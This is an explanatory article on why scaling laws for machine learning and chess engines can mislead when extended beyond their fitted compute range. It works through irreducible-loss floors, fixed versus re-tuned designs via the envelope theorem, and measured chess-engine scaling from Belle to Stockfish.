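# Why scaling laws fitted at one range of compute may fail at larger budgets

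## What is a scaling law, and what does extending one assume?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that gives a computer system's performance as a function of the resources it uses. In machine learning, those resources are model size, training data, and compute, which is the amount of calculation. Researchers measure compute for neural networks in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Chess engines look ahead through possible moves, so researchers usually measure their compute by the number of positions searched, called nodes.

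The word "law" overstates how well established scaling laws are. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts them with physical laws, which have centuries of precise experiment behind them, and adds that even the form of the scaling formula may be an artifact of how people fitted it.

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is its average prediction error on text. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. To get a scaling law, researchers train models at several compute budgets, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve to the results. Before each run, they choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each correction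 moves the model) and the batch size (how many examples go into each correction). These settings, the architecture, the algorithm and the rest of the training recipe make up the system's design, which is everything about it except the quantity being scaled up.

The fitted range is the span of compute that the measurements cover, and extrapolation is any use of the curve outside that span. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for neural networks in particle physics to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, with a largest budget of 3×10^18 FLOP. The researchers then trained five more models with up to 113 times that much compute, and the fitted law predicted the loss of all five to within one percent.

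Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond its data a law can safely be extended. In most of those papers, the largest model trained had no more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion.

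Developers extrapolate scaling laws because large training runs cost too much for trial and error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the compute bill for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, call it "prohibitively expensive" to test each alternative architecture, data mixture and setting at the target scale. Cost also limits how well anyone can check a law afterwards. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compared its laws with measured results at ten times the compute used to fit them. At a hundred times, a full comparison would have cost too much, so the researchers made one large run with the settings the laws prescribed and checked whether the result matched the forecast.

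### The power law and its floor

Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 describe the trend with a power law. In its simplest form it reads

L = a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the compute, and a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−b), and it does so everywhere on the curve. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log a − b·log C

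which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step stands for multiplication by the same factor, the law is therefore a straight line, and extending it takes no more than a ruler.

Real text is never fully predictable, though. However good the model, it cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will pick next. The more careful form of the law allows for this with a constant E, the irreducible loss, which the loss approaches but does not fall below:

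L = E + a·C^(−b)

The excess loss, L − E, follows a power law, so it makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. The curve of L itself bends, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms, and it flattens out towards E.

Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1, the first run has a loss of 2, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the excess over E. A forecaster who has only the first two runs and leaves out E draws a straight line through them.

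| Compute, relative to the first run | Actual loss | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 (in the fit) |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 (in the fit) |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.84 |

The line fits its two points perfectly, but by the fourth run it predicts a loss below the floor, which no amount of compute could reach. The forecaster's exponent is also too small, at about 0.12 against a true value of 0.30. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports the same problem in practice, where leaving out the irreducible loss can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. The forecaster therefore underestimates how fast the excess loss shrinks but is still too optimistic about the total loss.

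The exponent b also determines how much more compute an improvement requires. Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/b) times the compute, which is ten times as much when b is 0.30 and about a million times as much when b is 0.05.

### Elo, the measure for games

Programs that play chess or Go need a different yardstick, and the usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player's expected score against an opponent is then

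S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take roughly 76% of the points. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, has the same .76 in its official conversion table for leads of 198 to 206 points. After each game the rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one.

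The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. A 2400 player facing a 2200 player has the same expected score as an 1800 player facing a 1600 player, and adding 500 points to everybody's rating would not change any expected score.

A scaling law for Elo usually gives a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. When IBM's Deep Blue team was planning the hardware to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, it estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed (quoted in Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). By the formula above, a machine ten times faster should score 76% against the slower one.

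### Four assumptions

Anyone who extends a scaling law to a larger budget takes four things for granted.

Extending a scaling law assumes that the design stays the same or keeps changing by the same rule. Hyperparameters such as the learning rate need such a rule because their best values change as models grow. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) treats the best value of a hyperparameter as a power law in model size and data size. That is a reasonable approach, but it makes the loss forecast depend on a second extrapolation. If the rule for the learning rate becomes inaccurate at large scale, the loss forecast will be wrong too, even if the law for the loss would have held under good settings.

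Extending a scaling law assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the fitted range. That assumption can fail, just as an eight-year-old who grows six centimetres a year would be over three metres tall at forty if the rate held. Zhao and Ren describe three stretches in the curve of error against data: a plateau where the model does no better than a good guess, a middle stretch that follows the power law, and a second plateau at the irreducible error. A single exponent describes only the middle stretch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a fitted power law "summarizes a regime" and does not by itself identify the mechanism that produced it. Without knowing the mechanism, we cannot tell from the fit where the regime ends.

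Extending a scaling law to larger budgets assumes that other inputs grow along with compute. For a language model that reads its training text once, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a law fitted while both were growing does not describe what happens when the text runs out. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) extrapolates an earlier published law for training on limited text to larger compute budgets. For small and moderate amounts of text, the loss predicted at the law's own recommended settings falls and then rises as compute grows. The rise seems to come more from the training recipe than from the limited data, because the earlier work held the weight decay hyperparameter at fixed values, and combining the outputs of several models can restore steady improvement.

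In a plainer case from oil exploration, Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in BP's drilling success rate. But with computing power held constant, the success rate fell by 14 points a year because the easy wells were running out, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been far too high.

Extending a scaling law assumes that the measure of performance still means the same thing at larger budgets. This can fail for a relative measure such as the Elo rating in chess, which ranks players only against each other and so can stay flat even if everyone improves. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) studied 3.9 million games between human players from before and after autumn 2020, when much stronger chess engines became freely available for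 practice. Ratings hardly moved, but the share of draws, which is higher among stronger players, rose from about 24% to about 28%. Players rated 2000 after the change drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it. The data didn't include the moves or show who trained with an engine, so better play is the paper's interpretation of the draws. If that interpretation is right, players improved and their ratings didn't reflect it. Test scores for language models can mislead in a similar way when a multiple-choice test has hit its ceiling but the loss is still falling.

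### Three curves on the same axes

A graph of performance against compute can show three different things, and a slope measured on one of them can't be used to forecast the others.

A fixed-design curve shows how a single system's performance changes when it gets more compute and is otherwise left unchanged, as when a chess engine gets ten minutes a move instead of one. It helps someone who already owns the system decide whether a bigger machine is worth buying.

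If the settings can change, the relevant graph is the re-tuned curve, for which researchers choose the design's settings afresh at each budget and keep the best result. Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss as the minimum over learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters. To get the curve against compute, they then minimise again over the ways to divide a budget between model size and data. At any given budget, the re-tuned curve is at least as good as the fixed-design curve, because researchers can always keep the old settings. A developer planning a new large run can use the re-tuned curve to estimate how well a system of this kind could do with that much compute if it were set up properly.

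Re-tuning hyperparameters properly at each scale can take a lot of work. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to language models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many hyperparameter combinations they tried at each scale. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, the law was clearly visible but extrapolated poorly, and they got an accurate law only with 256. Many published curves that are treated as re-tuned probably used far fewer combinations, in which case their slopes reflect the quality of the tuning as well as the effect of compute.

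The historical curve plots real systems that people built over the years. Thompson and colleagues plotted chess programs from 1957 to 2019, as the computing power they used grew by a factor of about 10^8, and found that ratings rose by 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase. Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in rating. But the algorithms improved over the same period. The same paper cites an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 486 computer of 1994, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Because compute and algorithms improved together, the slope of the fitted line includes some of the gain from better algorithms, and the 88% may as well.

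The effects of compute and better algorithms are also hard to separate in language models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress in algorithms itself depended on the growth of compute, so one can't simply subtract that progress to find the effect of compute.

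A historical curve can help predict how good the best systems will be at a given budget, provided that designers keep improving them at the old rate. It doesn't show how much one particular program would gain from more compute, because some of the past improvement came from better programming. Someone who ran a 1980s chess engine on a machine ten times faster and expected 242 extra points would be wrongly expecting faster hardware alone to produce the gains that came from both.

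## How does a fixed design's curve differ from that of a design re-tuned for each budget?

The fixed-design curve and the re-tuned curve meet at the budget the designers tuned the system for. At every other budget, the fixed-design curve lies on or below the re-tuned one. If the settings vary smoothly, the two curves also have the same slope where they meet. A forecaster who uses measurements of one curve to predict the other can therefore work out the direction of the error.

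Write P(C, d) for the performance of design d with compute C, on a scale such as Elo where higher is better. V(C) is the best performance that any available design can reach with that much compute:

V(C) = the largest value of P(C, d) over all designs d

Suppose d₀ is the best design at budget C₀. Then P(C₀, d₀) = V(C₀). At any other budget, P(C, d₀) ≤ V(C), because V(C) is the maximum over all designs, including d₀. For loss, the inequality is reversed, so the fixed-design curve lies on or above the re-tuned one.

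The gap V(C) − P(C, d₀) is never negative and equals zero at C₀, so it has its minimum there. If the gap is smooth, its slope is zero at that minimum, so the two curves have the same slope at C₀. Mathematicians call this result the envelope theorem because V forms an envelope around the curves of all the individual designs.

More compute helps a re-tuned system in two ways. It improves performance directly, and it lets the designers move the settings to better values. But at C₀ the settings are already at their best, and near the top of a hill a small step in any direction hardly changes the height. For a small increase in compute, nearly all the gain is therefore the direct one, which the fixed design gets as well. The benefit of re-tuning only becomes important further away. If x is the number of tenfold increases above C₀, then close to the tuned budget

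gap ≈ ½·k·m²·x²

where m is the distance that the best value of a setting moves with each tenfold increase, and k measures how sharply performance falls when the setting is wrong. Doubling x makes the gap four times as large.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a design re-tuned at every budget gains 100 Elo points with each tenfold increase in compute, so it gains 100x points after x increases. The design has one setting, whose best value rises by one unit with each increase. A design loses 20 points if its setting is one unit off and 80 if it is two units off, so the loss grows with the square of the error. A design that keeps its original setting is x units off after x increases, so its total gain is 100x − 20x² points.

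| x | Compute, relative to the tuned budget | Re-tuned design | Fixed design | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/100 | −200 | −280 | 80 |
| −1 | 1/10 | −100 | −120 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 2.5 | about 316 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 180 |

Scaling up a design without re-tuning it understates what a redesign could achieve. A design re-tuned for each budget would gain 100 points from every tenfold increase in compute. The fixed design gains 80 points from the first increase, 40 from the second, and nothing overall from the third, because it peaks at x = 2.5 and then falls back. Someone who saw only the fixed design's results could easily conclude that compute had stopped being useful, when the problem is an out-of-date setting.

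A forecast from the same measurements can also be too high, depending on which design it is for. Extending the 80-point gain from the first step in a straight line gives a predicted gain of 240 points at x = 3. The re-tuned design gains 300 points by then, while the fixed design gains only 120.

Scaling a tuned design down gives a slope that is too steep to project upward. The experiment is tempting because small runs take little compute and the developer already has the design. With a hundredth of the compute, the fixed design loses 280 points, or 140 per tenfold step. Projecting that slope upward predicts a gain of 280 points with a hundred times the compute (x = 2), where the re-tuned design gains 200 and the fixed design only 120. The slope is too steep because the small runs did badly partly from having less compute and partly from using a setting that was wrong for their budget.

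The same holds for any formula in which the fixed-design curve touches the re-tuned curve V at C₀ and lies on or below it elsewhere. The fixed design's average slope is at most that of V between C₀ and a larger budget, and at least that of V between a smaller budget and C₀. Extrapolating the fixed design's steeper slope from below C₀ could still give the right answer by luck if V got steeper at larger budgets.

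A developer can better estimate the re-tuned slope by running the fixed design once on each side of the tuned budget and averaging the gains. In the example, the fixed design gains 120 points between x = −1 and x = 0 and 80 points between x = 0 and x = 1, which average to the re-tuned slope of 100. The error cancels exactly because the example gives the wrong setting the same penalty on both sides, so it would cancel only approximately in real measurements.

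### Cost curves and the Le Chatelier principle

Economists worked out the same geometry for factories. A factory of a given size is a fixed design, and output takes the place of compute. Average cost per unit measures performance, so lower is better. A firm with time to rebuild can choose the cheapest factory for each level of output. Its long-run cost curve therefore touches each factory's curve and never rises above it.

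Yinger (2020), in *Long-Run Average Cost Curves*, describes a mistake the economist Jacob Viner made about these curves in 1931. Viner wanted the long-run curve to pass through the lowest point of every factory's curve without rising above any of them. He had assumed that the best factory for a given output must also be running at the output where its own average cost is lowest. His draftsman, the mathematician Y. K. Wong, objected, and Viner complained in a footnote that he could not persuade Wong to follow his instructions. Viner conceded the point early in 1932 in a letter to Roy Harrod, who had drawn the curves correctly.

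In one family of cost curves that Yinger works through, the best factory for a given output can have its own lowest cost per unit at a very different output. If the lowest cost per unit across all factories is at 100 units, the best factory for making 60 units is one whose own cost per unit is lowest at 80. Bigger factories have lower costs per unit up to the 100-unit size, so it is cheaper to build a bigger one and run it below its own best output.

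Viner's mistake is just as easy to make with compute. A design usually scores highest at a different budget from the one where it beats all other designs. In the invented example, the fixed design performs best at x = 2.5, but it is a poor choice for that budget because a re-tuned design would have gained twice as many points.

The Le Chatelier principle concerns how strongly a system responds to a change when part of it can't adjust. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) illustrates it with a balloon, which shrinks less when squeezed if insulation traps the heat. He then applies it to a firm that uses labour and land. When wages rise, the firm hires less labour, and the cut is at least as large when the firm can also change how much land it uses as when its land is fixed.

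Samuelson points out that when a firm cuts labour, adjusting its land adds to the cut, whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes. If labour and land work best together, the firm also gives up some land, which makes the remaining workers less useful and leads to further cuts. If land can replace labour, the firm takes on more land and needs even fewer workers.

Like the envelope result, the Le Chatelier principle compares a maximum with and without an extra constraint. *An Extension of the Lechatelier Principle* (Samuelson, 1960) treats the principle as a mathematical theorem about maximising problems, and *Le Chatelier Principle* (Silberberg, 2018) gives a short derivation. The curve of the constrained maximum touches that of the unconstrained one at the starting point and, near that point, bends down more or bends up less. A fixed design is constrained, so just above the budget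 it was tuned for, its return on further compute falls faster, or rises more slowly, than that of a re-tuned design.

Silberberg stresses that the Le Chatelier principle is local, so it need not hold for large changes. Milgrom and Roberts extended it to large price changes in *The LeChatelier Principle* (1996). Silberberg explains that, for a profit-maximising firm, their version holds if using more of one input never makes another less productive. *The Le Chatelier Principle can be 'Expected' to Hold Globally* (1996) argues that a version for large changes fails in some cases but holds on average under weak conditions.

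The fixed-design curve can never rise above the re-tuned one, since V is a maximum by definition. But it can be steeper for a while if the old design falls well behind and then partly catches up. This limits what anyone can conclude about scaling laws from measurements far above the tuned budget. For example, if you ran an old chess engine at a thousand and ten thousand times its intended compute, you couldn't tell from those two runs whether a re-tuned engine gains more or less over that range.

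Developers often re-tune some settings and leave others alone, because changing an architecture is much harder than changing a learning rate. *Comparative statics with adjustment costs and the le Chatelier principle* (Dekel, Quah and Sinander, 2022) analyses choices that are costly to change. If raising one choice never makes raising another less attractive, and a larger change never costs less than a smaller one, the choices move in the same direction as they would if change were free, but no further.

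Even a partial adjustment can help a lot. Suppose the developer in the invented example moves the setting only half as far as it should go. At x = 3 the setting is then 1.5 units off instead of 3. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, it falls by three quarters, from 180 points to 45. The half-adjusted design gains 255 points, compared with 120 with no adjustment and 300 with a full one.

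### Where the argument breaks down

Many design choices don't vary smoothly. A network has a whole number of layers, and a chess program either uses a particular search method or doesn't. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, note that the standard envelope theorem requires continuous choices. With only a few possible designs, V follows one design's curve until another overtakes it, and V has a corner at that budget. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the slope result holds for any set of choices wherever V has a well-defined slope, so it can fail only at points such as these corners. Even there, the error has the same direction, because a design that overtakes another must have the steeper curve. However, the gap between the old design and the best one widens immediately instead of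 slowly at first.

A fixed design's curve can also have a corner. In an account reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019), Samuelson recalls objecting when Viner insisted that he could draw his curve through the bottoms of the U-shaped cost curves. Samuelson later realised that the drawing could work if the cost curves were V-shaped and larger factories didn't bring costs down too quickly. Similarly, suppose that a design falls 60 points further below the re-tuned curve for every tenfold step away from its tuned budget, in either direction, while the re-tuned curve rises by 100 points a step. The fixed design's slope is then 160 just below the tuned budget and 40 just above it. Neither matches the re-tuned slope of 100, however close to the tuned budget the measurements are.

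A new architecture is a harder case because V is the best performance over a given set of designs, and the new architecture enlarges that set. If it raises V at the tuned budget, the old design's curve no longer touches V there, and even the direction of the error becomes uncertain. Suppose in the invented example that a new architecture adds 150 points to V at the tuned budget but only 50 at ten times the compute. The new V is then flat between those budgets, while the old fixed design still gains 80 points. A historical curve includes many such changes, so we can't use the envelope argument to predict its slope.

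The curves also fail to touch at the intended budget if the designers didn't find the best settings for it. Suppose they mistakenly chose the setting that is right for x = 2. The design would start 80 points below V at x = 0 and catch up with it at x = 2, gaining 280 points while a system re-tuned for each budget gains 200. The gain from scaling this design up would therefore overstate the benefit of compute. To predict the direction of the error, a forecaster has to know which budget the settings actually suit, which may not be the one the developers intended.

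The argument doesn't help once a program reaches the maximum possible performance. If two programs play a game perfectly, extra compute can't improve either of them, so their curves are flat however well or badly their settings suit the budget. If only the re-tuned program has reached the maximum, the fixed one may still be improving, which would make its curve the steeper of the two.

The slope result can also fail when equipment is limited. In *The Wong-Viner Envelope Theorem*, Horsley and Wrobel (1996) identify capacity constraints as a common cause of corners in real cost curves, and reformulate the theorem to allow for them. An AI system's curve could have a similar corner at the tuned budget if the system had been improving by using more memory and ran out at exactly that budget.

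Some settings need no re-tuning. If a setting's best value doesn't move with compute, m in the formula for the gap is zero, and leaving the setting alone causes no error at any budget. Similarly, in Samuelson's example of the firm, being able to change the amount of land makes no difference to hiring if land and labor are independent. Even if a setting's best value drifts a long way, leaving the setting alone causes little error if performance barely depends on it. The developer therefore needs to re-tune the settings whose best values drift and which strongly affect performance. Finding them takes experiments at more than one budget, because tuning at a single budget doesn't show whether the best value moves.

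## What happens when chess engines get more compute than they were built for?

A chess engine chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. It lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on, with each move by either side counting as one ply. Where the search stops, an evaluation function scores the position on factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The engine then works back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

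More compute lets an engine search deeper, but each extra ply multiplies the number of positions to search. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) put the factor at about 38, or six with alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows that it is worse than an alternative. They had built Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Engines also store the positions they have searched in a hash table, so that they don't repeat the work when a different order of moves leads to the same position.

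Several of these parts work best at a particular speed. A more accurate evaluation function takes longer to compute, so the engine can examine fewer positions in the same time. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, note that in an ordinary software engine a better evaluation can slow the search so much that the program plays worse. Engines also cut short the lines that look unpromising, at the risk of overlooking a good move. In the forum thread *LMR testing* (2023), named after a rule for searching less promising moves less deeply, an engine developer reported that changes to such rules are the most sensitive to thinking time. A change that helps in fast games can hurt in slow ones, and vice versa.

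Hash memory can cause a similar problem, because a hash table big enough for a fast game can fill up in a slow one. Stockfish has been among the strongest engines for over a decade, and its developers tested the engine with its table shrunk to one megabyte. It lost about 48 Elo points with one minute per player and about 95 with four minutes.

The Deep Thought team learned from its next machine, Deep Thought 2, that the best design changes with speed. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) write in *Deep Blue System Overview* that the deeper a machine searches, the more selective its search should be, and that designers have to explicitly fill the gaps in its long-range chess knowledge. An engine that keeps its old settings on a much faster computer should therefore fall below the curve for engines re-tuned at each speed, as the envelope argument predicts.

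### Belle and the rule of 100 points per doubling

The best-known scaling law in computer chess comes from Belle, a special-purpose machine that Joe Condon and Ken Thompson built at Bell Laboratories. In the early 1980s Thompson had Belle play against itself, with one side searching deeper than the other. Hsu and colleagues give the gain at shallow depths as about 200 rating points per ply, or close to 100 for each doubling of speed. The two figures don't quite agree, because if each extra ply takes six times the compute, or about 2.6 doublings, 200 points per ply is only 77 per doubling. Thompson's first experiment averaged 246 points per ply, which gives 95 per doubling.

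Hsu and colleagues report that Belle's gains from deeper search tapered off seriously beyond eight plies, but that the tapering "did not actually happen" when faster machines arrived. Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, Carnegie Mellon's Hitech played well above the level that Belle's curve predicted for their speed. They conjecture that Belle wasn't optimised for greater speed and the later machines were. Selective search, for example, had worked poorly on the slow computers of Belle's time, but by the late 1980s every top program used it. On this reading, Thompson measured how a fixed design improved with speed, and later designers avoided the tapering by changing the design.

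That explanation is plausible, but it isn't clear that the gains from deeper search tapered much. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reviewed seven published self-play experiments, including both of Thompson's, and concluded that none had enough games per match to measure the differences reliably. Belle played only 20 games for each pair of search depths. By Heinz's formula, a side that scores 75% over 20 games could have a true expected score between 56% and 94%, which means a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Heinz found no tapering in Thompson's 1982 results and only a slight hint of it in the 1983 results.

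Heinz then ran the experiment with enough games, using Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, and playing between 1,050 and 3,000 games for each extra ply. Going from six plies to seven gained 169 points, and the gain fell with every further ply until it reached 84 for the step from 11 to 12. He could say with 95% confidence that the gains were shrinking, though not exactly how fast. The side with the deeper search lost about 11% of its games throughout, but it won less often and drew more as depth increased. Draws rose from 30% of games at the shallowest depths to 52% at the greatest.

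The figure per ply is now out of date. A contributor to jack512's forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimated that an extra ply adds about 50 points for today's more selective engines, but searching that extra ply often takes less than twice the compute.

### Forecasts for Deep Blue

By 1990 Deep Thought searched about 750,000 positions a second, and its results corresponded to a rating above 2600. The team was planning a successor that would search a billion positions a second. Hsu and colleagues wrote that year that if the observed relation between speed and strength held, the new machine would play at a level of 3400, about 500 points above the highest rating Kasparov had reached. That is a gain of 800 points over a little more than ten doublings of speed, or 77 points per doubling, so the forecast already assumed less than the rule of 100 points per doubling.

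Deep Blue was slower than planned, so it never properly tested the forecast for a billion positions a second. According to Campbell and colleagues, it averaged 126 million positions a second in long searches during its 1997 match against Kasparov, which it won by 3.5 points to 2.5. At 77 points per doubling, that speed should have given it a rating of about 3170. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (hippke, 2021), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives Kasparov's rating at the time as about 2860. Deep Blue's 58% score corresponds to a lead of 58 points, which implies a rating of about 2920. That is some 250 points below the extrapolation, although a rating estimated from six games can easily be off by 100 points or more.

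Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, drew a more cautious forecast from Thompson's results. He estimated that above a rating of 2500, each doubling of speed adds 40 points, and he expected a machine that searched 3.75 billion positions a second to reach about 3000. At Deep Blue's actual speed, the same rule gives about 2820, which is 100 points too low. The slower rate still fits better, though a six-game match gives only an uncertain rating.

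The Deep Blue team's extrapolation from 1995 came closest. Hsu and colleagues estimated that Deep Thought needed another 550 rating points to play Kasparov on equal terms. They thought this would require searching three plies deeper, and therefore at least 150 million positions a second. Deep Blue won narrowly at 126 million, but its design had changed a great deal by then. Campbell and colleagues describe a new chip whose evaluation function recognised over 8,000 features instead of about 6,400, and they spent most of the time between the 1996 and 1997 matches on evaluation. The forecast was right about how strong the next machine would be, but nobody knows how strong the old Deep Thought design would have been at the same speed.

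### Twelve doublings of Houdini 3

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos measured a single modern engine over a much wider range. He had Houdini 3 play against itself, with one side searching twice as many nodes per move as the other, and repeated the match at higher and higher speeds. The first six matches had about 5,000 games each, the next three about 2,000 and the last three about 1,000.

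| Nodes per move | Elo gain from doubling | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 18% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 23% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 27% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 33% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 38% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 47% |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 | 51% |
| 1,024,000 to 2,048,000 | 93 | 57% |
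| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 | 61% |
| 4,096,000 to 8,192,000 | 78 | 64% |

Someone who had measured only the first four doublings would have found an average gain of 257 points. At that rate, the next seven doublings would have added about 1,800 points, but Houdini gained only 892. A more careful forecaster might have noticed that the gains were shrinking and projected only the latest one, 208 points, but would still have predicted 1,456 points, over 60% too many.

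The fitted range was a poor guide partly because developers probably don't tune engines for such short searches. A computer that searches a million nodes a second gets through 2,000 in two milliseconds. hippke suggests that developers tune engines for competition games, which last from a few minutes to an hour and a half, and for the quick test games they use during development, at a few million nodes per move. Part of the steep start may therefore come from settings that don't work in searches that short.

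hippke found the same general shape by slowing down Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Starting from about 17.5 million nodes per move, the first halving cost 14 Elo points and the twelfth cost 335. The losses in between jump around, with one of 108 points followed by 67 and 53. The first matches had only 100 games, and the later ones up to 1,000.

These measurements also change the earlier estimate that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 home computer. That estimate comes from hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which converted general benchmarks of processor speed into chess strength. When hippke used measured Stockfish speeds instead, the date moved to 1997.

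### An old engine on a new computer

In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would show why chess engines had improved. He wanted to separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. In the first, the old engine runs on a computer from its own time, and the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it catches up. Each match gives a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old engine needs than the new one to play equally well.

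If the new engine always needs, say, a tenth of the old one's compute to play equally well, both matches give a factor of ten. If the new engine's advantage grows with compute, the second factor is larger. Christiano treated the first factor as the improvement at the amount of compute the old engine was built for, and the second as that improvement plus the gain from adapting to bigger computers.

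hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried both directions with two versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. In the other direction, Stockfish 13 stayed level when hippke cut its compute to 375,000 nodes per move against 10 million for Stockfish 3, which is a factor of 27 that hippke rounds to 30. The two factors are nearly the same, so there is no sign of adaptation here. But the second comparison rests on ten games, and all the games were fast. Good home computers had also become only about eight times faster between the two versions, which left little to adapt to.

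The gap was larger for Rebel 6, one of the leading engines of the mid-1990s. On the same modern computer, Stockfish 13 matched it while searching 800 times fewer nodes, 20,000 per move against 16 million. With equal time, Rebel won none of 1,911 games and drew 18, all as White, and hippke calculated a rating gap of 941 points, give or take 63. Subtracting that from Stockfish 13's published rating of 3630 puts Rebel 6 at 2689 on the modern computer. It had been rated 2415 on a Pentium 90 in 1996, so about 200 times the compute had added only 274 points, or about 36 per doubling. The old rule would have predicted a gain of over 760 points.

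If Stockfish 13 were simply 800 times as efficient as Rebel 6, Rebel should catch up when given 800 times the compute. To do so, it would have to gain 941 points in fewer than ten doublings, or about 98 per doubling. At 36 points per doubling, it would need 26 doublings, or roughly 70 million times the compute. That figure isn't a literal estimate, because it extends a line far beyond its data. Still, no realistic computer would let Rebel 6 reach Stockfish 13 at full speed, even though Stockfish 13 can match Rebel 6 with 1/800 of the compute.

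Some of this asymmetry would appear even if the old and new engines gained the same number of points as each other from any given doubling of compute. Engines gain many points per doubling at low compute and few at high compute. Slowing the new engine moves it down the steep part of its curve, so it soon loses its lead. Speeding up the old engine moves it along the flat part, so it needs many doublings to gain the same number of points. A large asymmetry in compute therefore doesn't prove that the new engine makes better use of each doubling.

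Checking that requires comparing the gains in Elo. Because hippke measured Stockfish 8 at many speeds, that engine can stand in for the new one. Stockfish 8's rating at 90,000 nodes is interpolated from its ratings at two measured speeds.

| | 90,000 nodes per move | 17.5 million nodes per move | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 | 274 |
| Stockfish 8 | about 2870 | 3302 | about 430 |
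| Stockfish 8's lead | about 455 | about 610 | about 160 |

On these figures, the newer software added about 455 points at the old compute budget, and the bigger computer added 274 points with the old software. The remaining 160 points or so appear only when the new software runs on the new hardware, and they correspond to Christiano's third effect. Because of them, the split between hardware and software depends on which one changes first. hippke ran the old engine on new hardware and credited compute with 23% of the total improvement from Rebel 6 on a Pentium to Stockfish 13 on a modern PC. Compute's share would have been larger if the software had changed first.

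### How far to trust the Rebel result

The 160 points attributed to adaptation depend on ratings from different lists. Rebel's 2415 comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association in 1996, while the Stockfish ratings come from a later list with different opponents. In 2000 the Swedish association lowered all its computer ratings by 100 points because the top ones looked too high against human players. That correction raises Rebel's gain from the modern computer to 374 points and reduces the part due to adaptation to about 60.

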